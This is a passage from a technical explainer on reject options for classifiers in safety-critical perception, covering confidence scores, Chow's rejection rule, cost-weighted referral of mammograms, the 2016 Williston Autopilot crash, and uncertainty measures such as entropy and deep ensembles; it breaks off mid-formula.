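# Rejecting Hard Inputs in Safety-Critical Perception: Autonomous Driving and Tumour Detection

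## What is a reject option, and why do driving and tumour detection call for one?

A reject option lets a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, give no answer on an input. Engineers add one to a perception system (software that works out what is there from camera images or other sensor readings) so that the system can leave the decision to something else when it would probably be wrong. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace research on the idea back to 1970, before today's neural networks. Researchers usually justify the reject option with two applications, self-driving cars and the detection of tumours in medical scans.

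On a foggy country road at dusk, a car's camera might record a pale upright shape, a few dozen pixels tall, at the edge of the lane. The shape could be a person about to cross or a post with a reflector. A network without a reject option has to assign it to one of its classes. If the network mistakes a person for a post, the car keeps its speed, and if it mistakes a post for a person, the car brakes hard unnecessarily with traffic behind it.

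Dense glandular tissue and most tumours both show up white on a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, so a whitish patch could be either. Answering "healthy" may send a woman with a tumour home until her next screening, while answering "cancer" may call a healthy woman back for more imaging and perhaps a needle biopsy. In both scenes the two possible answers were almost equally likely, and whoever acts on the forced answer has no way of knowing that.

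### From pixels to a class probability

A neural network for images takes the brightness values of the pixels and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, each of which forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Training sets the weights: an algorithm adjusts them over many labelled examples so as to make the correct labels more probable. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which can be of any size. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. For logits z1 to zK, the probability of class k is

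exp(zk) / (exp(z1) + … + exp(zK)).

If a network gives a mammogram a logit of 2 for "healthy" and 1 for "cancer", softmax converts these to probabilities of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73 for healthy and 0.27 for cancer. The network predicts the class with the largest probability. That probability, 0.73 here, commonly serves as the confidence score, which a system uses to rank its inputs from safest to riskiest.

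Softmax has no output for "none of these", because its probabilities always sum to one over the classes the designers chose. Given a photograph of a cat, the mammography network still divides the probability between "healthy" and "cancer", and the split can be as uneven as 0.99 to 0.01.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write a classifier with a reject option as a pair of functions, f and g. The ordinary classifier is f, while g returns 1 or 0 for each input. The pair outputs f's answer when g is 1 and "don't know" when g is 0. In its simplest form, g compares the confidence score with a fixed number, called the threshold. The system accepts inputs that score at or above the threshold and rejects the rest. Abstaining means using the reject option. Abstention becomes deferral when a named other party (a sensor, a person, a second model) takes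 the decision. The fallback is whatever handles a rejected input, such as a second sensor, a radiologist, the driver, a remote assistant or a safe stop.

### Ten mammograms

The ten invented images below illustrate the remaining terms. They run from highest to lowest confidence and include a far higher proportion of cancers than any real screening programme would find.

| Image | Network's answer | Confidence | Truth | Right? |
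|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | 0.98 | healthy | yes |
| 2 | cancer | 0.97 | cancer | yes |
| 3 | healthy | 0.95 | healthy | yes |
| 4 | healthy | 0.94 | cancer | no |
| 5 | cancer | 0.90 | cancer | yes |
| 6 | healthy | 0.88 | healthy | yes |
| 7 | healthy | 0.80 | healthy | yes |
| 8 | cancer | 0.70 | healthy | no |
| 9 | healthy | 0.65 | healthy | yes |
| 10 | healthy | 0.55 | cancer | no |

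Without a reject option, the network gets three of the ten cases wrong, an error rate of 30%. It flags two of the four cancers, so its sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) is 50%. It clears five of the six healthy cases, so its specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared) is 83%.

With a threshold of 0.75, the system accepts images 1 to 7 and rejects 8, 9 and 10. Its coverage, the share of all inputs that it accepts, is 70%. Its selective risk, the error rate on accepted inputs, is one in seven, or 14%. The system rejects image 9, which the network classified correctly, and accepts image 4, a cancer that the network classified as tumour-free with a confidence of 0.94.

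Whether the patients are better off depends on the three rejected images. Suppose a radiologist reads them and gets one wrong. There are then two errors in ten, one from the network and one from the radiologist, and the system risk, the error rate over all inputs with the fallback's errors counted, is 20%. In general,

system risk = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × the fallback's error rate on rejected inputs.

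If the radiologist gets two of the three wrong, the system risk is 30%, the same as with forced answers. If the radiologist gets all three wrong, it rises to 40%. The selective risk is 14% in all these cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv measure coverage and selective risk, which is understandable because a benchmark of labelled photographs has no fallback to measure.

Moving the threshold trades coverage against selective risk, and the plot of one against the other is the risk–coverage curve. In the example, a threshold of 0.96 accepts two images with no errors; 0.92 accepts four images, with a selective risk of 25%; 0.75 gives 14% at 70% coverage; 0.60 gives 22% at 90%; and accepting everything gives 30%. If the score ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the curve would never fall as coverage grows. Here it rises to 25% at four images and then falls, because image 4 is a confident mistake.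 Real curves are smoother because they are computed from thousands of images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv's network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it answered everything, and 0.9% on the 79% of test images it accepted under a strict threshold.

Calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right, is separate from ranking. The ten scores average 0.83 while the network is right 70% of the time, which suggests overconfidence, though ten images are weak evidence. If an engineer halved every score and the threshold, the calibration would change greatly, but the system would still reject the same three images. Ranking is enough to decide which images go to the radiologist first. Calibration matters when the score is used as a probability, as in a rule that the car should slow down whenever the chance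 of a pedestrian ahead exceeds one in a thousand.

### Ambiguous, unfamiliar and degraded inputs

A low confidence score does not tell anyone why the input is hard, and the reason decides what would help.

An input is ambiguous when the image does not contain enough information to determine the answer. Hendrickx and colleagues describe this as a region where examples of two classes overlap, as when the same white patch occurs in women with cancer and in women without. More training data will not resolve the ambiguity. From ten thousand more such patches, the network could learn at most that 30% are tumours. An output of 0.30 would then be perfectly calibrated but would not show whether a particular patch is a tumour. Different information does help, such as an ultrasound scan, last year's mammogram or, for the car, another half second of approach. Hendrickx and colleagues also count as ambiguous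 the errors of a model too simple for its task, such as one that can only draw a straight boundary where the true boundary is curved. Extra data does not remove those errors either, though a richer model may.

An input can be perfectly sharp and still be unfamiliar because the training set contained nothing like it. Examples include an overturned truck or scans from a new mammography machine with a different contrast. Such a difference between the inputs met in use and those used for training and testing is called distribution shift. More data does help here if it includes the unfamiliar cases, but someone has to find and label those examples. The problem never disappears completely, because no training set holds every imaginable situation, as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, and the world keeps changing after training ends.

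Degraded inputs are those spoiled by the sensor or the setting, for example by glare, fog, dirt on the lens, or a breast positioned partly outside the frame. More training data helps only partly. A network trained on foggy scenes can learn to use whatever contrast the fog leaves, but no number of mammograms will restore tissue that the detector did not record. It is often better to wipe the lens or repeat the exposure.

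Much of the literature divides uncertainty into two categories. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise inherent in the observations and does not shrink with more data, from epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the model itself and can be removed with enough data. Ambiguous inputs fit the aleatoric category and unfamiliar inputs the epistemic one. Degraded inputs are harder to classify, because Kendall and Gal treat sensor noise as aleatoric, whereas Hendrickx and colleagues list broken sensors among the causes of novelty. In Kendall and Gal's experiments on street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty rose at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera. In one case where the network missed a footpath, epistemic uncertainty rose but aleatoric uncertainty did not.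 They conclude that a system that estimates only aleatoric uncertainty cannot identify inputs unlike its training data. Whether epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data can remove is still disputed, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects that view in its title.

The cause of the difficulty also matters for the choice of fallback. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) compares a network that abstains to a medical expert who cannot reach a conclusion from an X-ray. Such an expert usually orders another test. If a system instead passes an ambiguous image to a second reader, who sees the same pixels, it may get only another guess. If the image is unfamiliar to the system, a human reader may well do better, since people can recognise an overturned truck without having studied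 thousands of them.

### Cars and clinics as the standard examples

Three papers from the first half of 2017 show how driving and tumour detection became arguments for a reject option. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a driving network that can tell when it does not know how to respond, disengages in advance and alerts the human driver to take over. They also use this example to justify their method. Earlier work assigned a penalty to each error and each rejection and minimised the total, but Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that anyone could sensibly set a penalty for disengaging an autopilot. They instead let the user choose a tolerable error rate, and their procedure looks for a threshold that meets it with high probability.

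Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) discuss both driving and medical diagnosis in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They write that if a car's detection network cannot confidently determine whether something is in the way, the car should rely more on other sensors, such as radar or lidar, for braking. If a diagnostic network has low confidence, control should pass to a doctor. Both arrangements depend on the network having low confidence when it should, which the paper tests. By their definition, a calibrated network gets 80 of 100 predictions right when it makes each with a confidence of 0.8.

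Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Greater depth, greater width and a lighter penalty on large weights during training were each associated with worse calibration. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown that these factors caused it, but they offer a plausible mechanism. A network's training score improves as it gives the correct label a higher probability, so once it classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, it can improve the score further only by becoming more confident. During part of one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

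Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number fitted on held-out images. With a temperature of 2, the mammogram with logits of 2 and 1 gets a confidence of 0.62 instead of 0.73. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. Researchers still study the method, for example in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026). The finding of overconfidence describes the image networks of 2017, not current ones.

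Guo and colleagues, like Geifman and El-Yaniv, ran these experiments on standard benchmarks rather than on a car or in a clinic. They use the car and the doctor as motivation. Both groups therefore assume that the driver is awake, that the other sensor detects the obstacle and that the doctor reads the scan correctly.

### The crash of May 2016

Kendall and Gal begin with the first fatality involving an assisted driving system, which they say happened because the perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They argue that if the system had been able to assign high uncertainty to that mistake, it might have made a better decision and would likely have avoided the disaster. If true, this supports a reject option much more strongly than a hypothetical example would, so the claim is worth checking.

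The explanation that the bright sky played a part goes back at least to Tesla, the car's manufacturer. DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reported Tesla's account that the camera had failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky. In its blog post, reproduced on a University of Waterloo page, Tesla wrote that neither the driver nor Autopilot, its driver-assistance suite, had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". That wording describes a failure to notice the trailer, which is not quite the same as classifying it as sky.

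*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report by the independent US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a fatal crash near Williston, Florida. On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east at 74 mph, with Autopilot controlling its speed and steering, when an oncoming truck turned left across its lanes. The car passed under the trailer, and the car's driver died. The weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told investigators that glare was not a problem. A white trailer can still have little contrast against a pale sky, but nobody can check what the camera recorded because the images recovered from the car were unrelated to the crash. The logs contain no sign that the automation detected the truck, and the NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify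 the truck".

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gave the technical reason in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). The camera's processor relied on a large set of images of the rear ends of vehicles, in which the side of a trailer would not have counted as a true target. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. Automatic braking required both sensors to agree, and the designers of such systems were also trying to avoid unnecessary braking. When NHTSA tested a 2015 Model S and a comparable Mercedes on a track, neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing its path. That result is strong evidence against the sky as the main explanation, since the cars failed on crossing traffic without any white trailer. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving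 Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a later crash that supports the same conclusion. In March 2019, another Tesla under partial automation hit a crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, at 6:17 a.m., before sunrise.

This evidence suggests that the trailer at Williston was an unfamiliar input rather than a degraded one. That fits Kendall and Gal's theory better than their own account of the crash does, because they expect epistemic uncertainty to rise on inputs unlike the training data.

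It is much less clear that a high uncertainty estimate would have saved the driver. When the camera detected an object but could not classify it as a vehicle, the car was already designed to brake only if the radar detected the object too. Otherwise it drove on, as it would have if it had confidently classified the road as clear, so abstaining makes no difference when the fallback is to continue. The other fallback was the driver. The truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds according to NHTSA's reconstruction, and for up to 10.4 seconds according to the NTSB's, so an early warning might have helped. But in the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active on that trip, the system detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, together with the car driver's inattention, which it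 attributed to overreliance on the automation. It named Autopilot's design, which allowed him to disengage for so long, as a contributing factor.

### The two cases compared

The same definitions and arithmetic apply to driving and screening, and in both the dangerous class is rare, which makes the error rate alone a poor guide. If one mammogram in a hundred shows a cancer, a network that labels every mammogram "healthy" has an error rate of 1% and a sensitivity of zero. The error rate also counts a missed cancer and a needless recall as one error each, although they do very different harm. The two cases differ in most other respects, most sharply in how long the fallback has to act.

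| | Driving | Screening mammography |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds (roughly 7 to 10 at Williston) | Days or weeks |
| Fallback | Second sensor, driver, remote assistant or safe stop | Radiologist, who can order further imaging or a biopsy |
| Frequency of the dangerous class | Rare: almost all camera frames show nothing that calls for emergency braking | Rare: almost all women screened have no breast cancer |
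| Cost of a miss | A collision within seconds, possibly fatal, also for people outside the car | A later diagnosis, in some women as an interval cancer (one diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening) |
| Cost of a false alarm | Sudden braking, with the risk of a collision from behind | Recall, more imaging, anxiety and sometimes a biopsy |
| Cost of rejecting | A hurried handover to a driver who may not be watching, or a stop in traffic | A radiologist's time and a longer wait for the result |

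## When does refusing to answer reduce the total number of errors?

A reject option moves a decision from the network to a fallback, which can also be wrong and nearly always has other drawbacks. It helps only on inputs where leaving the decision to the network would be worse. In 1957, C. K. Chow turned this comparison into a rule for machines that read printed characters, where the fallback was a second scan or a person who inspected the character. In 1970, he worked out how errors fall as rejections rise. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

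### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and a rejection costs d, a number between 0 and 1. For a particular image, let m be the probability of the most likely class. If the system answers with that class, it is wrong with probability 1 − m, so the expected cost of answering is

m × 0 + (1 − m) × 1 = 1 − m.

Any other class would be wrong at least as often. Rejecting costs d whatever the truth turns out to be. The system should therefore reject when d < 1 − m, which is the same as

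m < 1 − d.

This is Chow's rule. No other rule can have a lower expected loss over all the images, because this one picks the action with the lower expected loss for each image. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) still gives it as the standard result. With d = 0.25, the system rejects whenever its confidence is below 0.75, the threshold used for the ten mammograms above. Using 0.75 treats four rejections as being as bad as one error, even if an engineer picked it only because it looked reasonable.

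With two classes, the system rejects when p, the probability of one of them, lies between d and 1 − d, so between 0.2 and 0.8 for d = 0.2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know whether p is above or below each limit, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The rejection range disappears once d exceeds 0.5, because guessing at random between two classes has an expected loss of 0.5, which is then lower than the loss from rejecting.

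Rejection also becomes less effective as more inputs are rejected. At the threshold, the network errs with probability d. If d = 0.2, rejecting a hundred more inputs there removes about 20 of the network's errors and 80 of its correct answers. Chow illustrated this with two classes whose measurements follow bell curves of equal width. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, the formulas in the 1970 paper give the following figures.

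| Rejection cost d | Share of inputs rejected | Network errors, as a share of all inputs | Extra rejections per error removed since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 15.9% | – |
| 0.2 | 33% | 4.5% | about 3 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.8% | about 7 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 0.7% | about 14 |

In the last row, two thirds of the characters go to the fallback. "Removed" means only that the network no longer makes the error, since Chow did not measure how the fallback handled the rejected characters.

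Another result in the 1970 paper is that an engineer can calculate the network's error rate without checking a single answer. An accepted input with a highest probability of m has a chance of 1 − m of being wrong, so adding up 1 − m over the accepted inputs gives the expected number of errors. Chow wrote this as an integral over the rejection curve,

E(d) = −∫ t dR(t), with t running from 0 to d,

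where R(t) is the share of inputs rejected at rejection cost t and E(d) is the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong. This was useful because finding errors in a large test set took human inspection, while a machine could count its own rejections. It works only if the probabilities are right, though. For the ten mammograms, the calculation predicts 1.7 errors without rejection, and the network made three. An overconfident network will always look better by this method than it is.

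### When a missed cancer costs more than a needless recall

Weighting every error equally makes little sense in screening. Chow's 1957 paper gave each kind of error its own weight, because reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9. The method is to multiply each outcome's weight by its probability, add up the results for each possible action, and take the action with the smallest total. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) works out the general two-class case, in which two thresholds replace the single one.

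Suppose a mammogram has probability p of showing a cancer. The system can clear the woman, recall her for further tests, or refer the image to a radiologist. We give a missed cancer a penalty of 100, a false recall 1, and a referral 0.2. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. We also assume that recall always finds a cancer if there is one, so recalling a woman who has cancer adds no penalty.

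If the radiologist never makes a mistake, the expected costs are:

- clear: 100p
- recall: 1 − p
- refer: 0.2

Referring has a lower expected loss than clearing when 0.2 < 100p, so when p > 0.002. It has a lower expected loss than recalling when 0.2 < 1 − p, so when p < 0.8. The system should therefore refer every image with p between 0.002 and 0.8, clear those below that range, and recall the women whose images are above it. If it could not refer images, it would recall every woman with p above 1/101 (about 0.01), where 100p equals 1 − p.

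Under these costs, the system would refer eight of the ten mammograms, all except images 2 and 5, at a total cost of 1.6. It would refer image 4, the cancer that the network classified as healthy with a confidence of 0.94, because the image's p of 0.06 is far above 0.002. With the plain threshold of 0.75, the system would accept image 4 and miss the cancer, bringing the total cost to 100.6.

Now suppose that the radiologist misses 15% of the cancers among the referred images but raises no false alarms. A referral then costs 0.2 plus the expected cost of a miss:

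0.2 + 0.15 × 100 × p = 0.2 + 15p.

Referring is better than clearing when 0.2 + 15p < 100p, which gives p > 0.0024. It is better than recalling when 0.2 + 15p < 1 − p, which gives p < 0.05. The upper limit has dropped from 0.8 to 0.05, while the lower limit has hardly moved.

The reason is that referral replaces a different decision at each limit. Near the lower limit, the alternative is to clear the woman, which misses every cancer, so a radiologist who finds 85% of them is almost as valuable as one who finds them all. Near the upper limit, the alternative is recall, which on the assumption above never misses a cancer. Referral can then at best avoid a needless recall, a loss of 1, and it may miss a real cancer, a loss of 100. At p = 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 for recall and 7.7 for referral to this radiologist.

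| Share of referred cancers the radiologist misses | Refer from p = | Refer up to p = |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0020 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.0021 | 0.13 |
| 15% | 0.0024 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.0029 | 0.026 |
| 50% | 0.0040 | 0.016 |

The system stops referring cases only when the radiologist misses about 80% of referred cancers. Even an inaccurate radiologist is worth consulting at this referral penalty, but only about women whom the system would otherwise clear or recall on very slight suspicion.

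The assumption that recall finds every cancer has little effect on the upper limit. If the tests after recall miss 5% of cancers, they also miss 5% of those that the radiologist sends on. The expected loss is then 1 + 4p for recall and 0.2 + 19.25p for referral, and the upper limit moves only from 0.050 to 0.052. False alarms by the radiologist have a somewhat larger effect. If recall is again perfect but the radiologist recalls 10% of the healthy women referred, the band runs from about 0.0035 to 0.044.

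With the 15% miss rate, the images to refer to the radiologist are those that the network classifies as healthy with a confidence between 0.95 and 0.998, which the usual confidence score ranks among the safest. The images with the lowest scores, where p is close to 0.5, should go straight to recall. If these costs are even roughly right, a system that rejects its least confident answers would therefore send the radiologist the wrong images.

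Small errors in very low probabilities can also change the decision. A network that outputs 0.002 where the true frequency is 0.004 would clear women whom it should refer. As Hendrickx and colleagues note, Chow's rule assumes that the scores are the true class probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Another approach uses the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. Engineers pick the two points on the curve that minimise the total cost on labelled cases, so they don't need to treat the scores as probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes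 this method as equivalent to Chow's rule in theory and better on real data sets. However, the labelled set must be large, because setting a threshold near 0.002 requires enough cancers among images that almost never contain one.

### Counting the errors of the whole system

To see whether a reject option lowers the number of errors, and not just their expected cost, we can again count every error as one. As above, system risk is the average of the network's error rate on accepted inputs and the fallback's error rate on rejected inputs, weighted by the share of inputs each handles.

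A network that misclassifies 500 of 10,000 images might have a selective risk of 1% with a threshold that accepts 80% of them. It would then make 80 errors on the 8,000 accepted images. The other 420 errors would be among the 2,000 rejected images, so the network would have been wrong on 21% of those.

If the fallback gets 15% of the rejected images wrong, it makes 300 errors, and the system makes 380 in total, down from 500. If the fallback gets 25% wrong, it makes 500 errors, and the total rises to 580.

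The general condition follows from splitting the network's error rate without rejection in the same way:

error rate without rejection = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × the network's error rate on rejected inputs.

Subtracting this from the system risk removes the first term, because the network answers the accepted inputs either way. What remains is

change in error rate = (1 − coverage) × (the fallback's error rate − the network's error rate, both on rejected inputs).

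Rejection reduces total errors exactly when the fallback does better than the network on the inputs the network rejects. In the example, the break-even point is 21%. At Williston, where the car's fallback was to drive on, the difference in the bracket would have been zero.

None of the usual measures of a reject option tests this condition. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one that comes closer than selective risk because it also covers the rejected inputs. It is the share of all inputs that the system either accepts and gets right or rejects and would have got wrong. In the example, the system accepts 7,920 images that it gets right and rejects 420 that it would have got wrong, so it scores 83.4%. That is lower than the 95% it would score without rejection, because the measure counts as failures the 1,580 rejected images that the network would have classified correctly. The measure rates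 how precisely the system picks out its own mistakes, but it ignores how well the fallback handles the rejected images. The score is 83.4% whether the fallback brings the total down to 380 errors or pushes it up to 580.

### Why the fallback's average error rate is the wrong figure

The error rate that people usually know for a radiologist, a driver or a second sensor is an average over all kinds of input. Using that average in the formula usually gives too optimistic a result, because the rejected inputs are selected for being hard, and some of what makes an image hard for a network, such as fog hiding a pedestrian, also makes it hard for a person.

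Suppose radiologist A would make 400 errors on the 10,000 images, an average of 4%. Applying that rate to the 2,000 rejected images gives 80 errors on them and a system total of 160. But if 300 of A's 400 errors fall among the rejected images, the real total is 380. A's error rate would then be 15% on the rejected images and 1.25% on the rest, which still averages 4% overall.

Averages can even put the readers in the wrong order, as a comparison with two more invented radiologists shows.

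| Radiologist | Errors reading all 10,000 images | Errors on the 2,000 rejected images | System total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 300 | 380 |
| B | 600 | 200 | 280 |
| C | 480 | 460 | 540 |

Fallback B is worse on average than the network, which makes 500 errors, but it gives the lowest total because its mistakes are mostly on images that the network handles well. Fallback C is better on average than the network but makes the system worse, because it struggles with the same images as the network. Whether a fallback helps depends on how much its errors overlap with the network's, which averages don't show. Measuring this requires the fallback's results on inputs that the system has actually rejected, which is one reason to run trials of referral.

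A clinic that already employs radiologists would also want to compare the system with the radiologists working alone. With A as the fallback, the combination makes 380 errors and A alone makes 400, so the reject option improves accuracy only slightly. Its main benefit is that A reads 2,000 images instead of 10,000. C makes 480 errors when reading every image, fewer than the network and C make in combination. A combination makes fewer errors than either the network or the fallback alone only if the network is better on the accepted inputs and the fallback is better on the rejected ones.

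Even a fallback that passes this test on average may make more errors than the network on some of the rejected inputs. For example, the 2,000 rejected images might consist of 1,000 with the lowest confidence, on which the network would make 340 errors and radiologist A 200, and 1,000 just below the threshold, on which the network would make 80 and A 100. If the system rejects only the first group, the network makes 160 errors and A makes 200, so the total falls from 380 to 360. Coverage rises to 90%, but selective risk also rises, from 1% to 1.8%. A developer who tunes the threshold for the lowest selective risk would therefore choose the system that makes more errors.

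Chow's rule has the same problem if d is a constant, because the cost of rejecting includes the fallback's likely errors, which differ from one input to the next. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost is a function of the input, c(x), and the system rejects when the highest class probability is at most 1 − c(x). Hendrickx and colleagues acknowledge that the cost may vary, but report that the literature typically treats it as constant. If the fallback is a person, the system needs an estimate of how likely that person is to be wrong on each image to use c(x).

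### The price of the rejection itself

The calculations for the 10,000 images include only one drawback of rejection, the fallback's mistakes, but there are usually others. Rejecting an image takes up a radiologist's time and lengthens the wait, and a woman called back to the clinic may spend days expecting a cancer diagnosis. A car that stops whenever it is unsure holds up traffic.

Let k be this extra cost per rejection, measured in errors. Rejecting a group of inputs then pays only if

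the network's error rate − the fallback's error rate > k,

with both rates again taken on the rejected inputs. For the network and radiologist A at 80% coverage, the difference is 21% − 15%, or 0.06. The 2,000 referrals prevent 120 errors, so it takes about 17 referrals to prevent one. If each referral does a tenth as much harm as an error, the 2,000 referrals cost as much as 200 errors. The system makes fewer errors than before and is still worse overall. A perfect fallback would prevent 420 errors, one for about every five referrals, and would be worth using at the same price.

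Rejecting images also helps some women and harms others. Of the 2,000 women whose images the system rejects, 1,580 would have received the right answer from the network immediately. Referral delays their answer, and the radiologist may get it wrong.

In the three-way tumour example, each referral carries a penalty of 0.2. If the penalty is 0.5 instead, perhaps because the woman has to come in for an ultrasound scan, the referral band for a radiologist who misses 15% of cancers shrinks from 0.0024–0.05 to 0.0059–0.031. If the penalty exceeds about 0.84, the band vanishes, and the system should clear or recall everyone itself. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method for cases where the limit is capacity. It minimises the total penalty for errors while keeping the share of rejected inputs under a fixed ceiling. If A had time for only 1,000 images,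 the ceiling would happen to produce the better of the two thresholds above.

For a car, the harm from a rejection depends heavily on where it happens. Suppose a safe stop is as bad as 0.02 of an error on an empty residential street and 0.4 of an error in a motorway tunnel. Under Chow's rule with a varying penalty, the car should stop on the street whenever its confidence is below 0.98, and in the tunnel only when it is below 0.6. A network with 90% confidence should therefore reject on the street and answer in the tunnel, so a single fixed threshold would be wrong in at least one of the two places.

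Someone has to put numbers on these costs. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) calls this non-trivial because the costs depend on the field, the users and the application, and warns that a poor specification can skew the threshold. The tumour example is fairly sensitive to such choices. If a missed cancer costs as much as 50 false recalls instead of 100, with the referral cost back at 0.2 and the miss rate still 15%, both limits of the referral band roughly double, to 0.0047 and 0.094. A woman with p = 0.003 now gets a clear result instead of a referral, and one with p = 0.07 goes to the radiologist instead of directly to further tests.

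## How does a neural network tell which inputs are too hard?

Chow's rule requires true probabilities, but a neural network only estimates them. Engineers therefore have to choose a score that can be computed for every input and tends to be low where the network is wrong. Possible scores differ in what they detect, how much computation they need per image, and which mistakes they miss.

### Scores from a single pass

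The simplest confidence score is the highest softmax probability, which researchers also call the softmax response. It costs nothing extra, because the network has already computed it. Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest:

H = −(p1 ln p1 + … + pK ln pK).

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. A system that uses this measure rejects the inputs with the highest entropy.

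Suppose that a car's network sorts roadside objects into pedestrians, cyclists and posts, and produces these outputs for two images:

| Image | Logits | Pedestrian, cyclist, post | Highest probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 2, 1.4, −2 | 0.64, 0.35, 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

For image A, the entropy is 0.67 × 0.41 + 0.24 × 1.41 + 0.09 × 2.41, or about 0.83. Image A is safer than image B when judged by highest probability, but less safe when judged by entropy.

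If every error is equally bad and the probabilities are right, Chow's rule favours the highest probability as the score. But a car should brake for pedestrians and cyclists alike, so it matters most whether the object is a person at all. The chance of a post is 9% in A and 1% in B, which makes B the easier image. Entropy also ranks B as easier, but only by luck, because B's entropy would still be 0.71 if its second most likely class were "post" instead of "cyclist". For braking, an engineer would do better to add the pedestrian and cyclist probabilities and apply a threshold to the sum. With only two classes, such as "healthy" and "cancer", entropy always falls as the highest probability rises, so both scores rank the images in the same order.

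Both scores also inherit the faults of the softmax output. Rabanser illustrates one with a linear classifier that has to separate two clouds of a thousand points each. When he moved the clouds together until they overlapped, the classifier still gave high probabilities across large parts of the plane where points of either class could occur. Unfamiliar inputs, such as the photograph of a cat, can also get high probabilities.

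### Comparing several networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, each from different random starting weights. The usual confidence score is the highest probability after averaging their outputs. Averaging can hide disagreement between the networks, as two more invented images show.

| | Image C | Image D |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
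| Network 2 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Network 3 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.75, 0.15 |
| Average | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

Images C and D have the same averaged probabilities, the highest of which is 0.60. A common measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average minus the average of the separate entropies. For C this is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, and for D it is 0.90 − 0.59 = 0.31. Image C looks like an ambiguous input, for which all the networks have learned the same probabilities. Image D looks like an unfamiliar one, for which the training data did not determine the answer and the networks extrapolate differently. An engineer who wants to choose a fallback according to the cause of the difficulty needs both the highest averaged probability and the disagreement.

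An ensemble of ten networks needs ten training runs and ten passes per image. It typically fails when the networks agree on a wrong answer. They usually learn from the same images and labels, so if no training image shows the side of a trailer, their agreement about what they see in a picture of one is weak evidence that they are right.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but here they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times, and use the average or spread of the outputs. This saves training time but not running time. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) used 100 passes per image in their paper *SelectiveNet*. If each pass took 20 milliseconds and they ran one after another, a car at 108 km/h would travel 60 metres before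 it had a score. The same two-second delay would matter little in radiology. The extra passes also did not reduce errors in this case. On CIFAR-10, with 80% coverage, the error rate on accepted images was 1.08% with Monte Carlo dropout and 1.05% with the softmax probability from a single pass.

Rabanser proposes a score that uses earlier versions of the same network. During training, engineers routinely save copies called checkpoints. His method runs an image through T of them and checks which ones give a different class from the final network:

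instability = sum over t of (t/T)^k × a_t,

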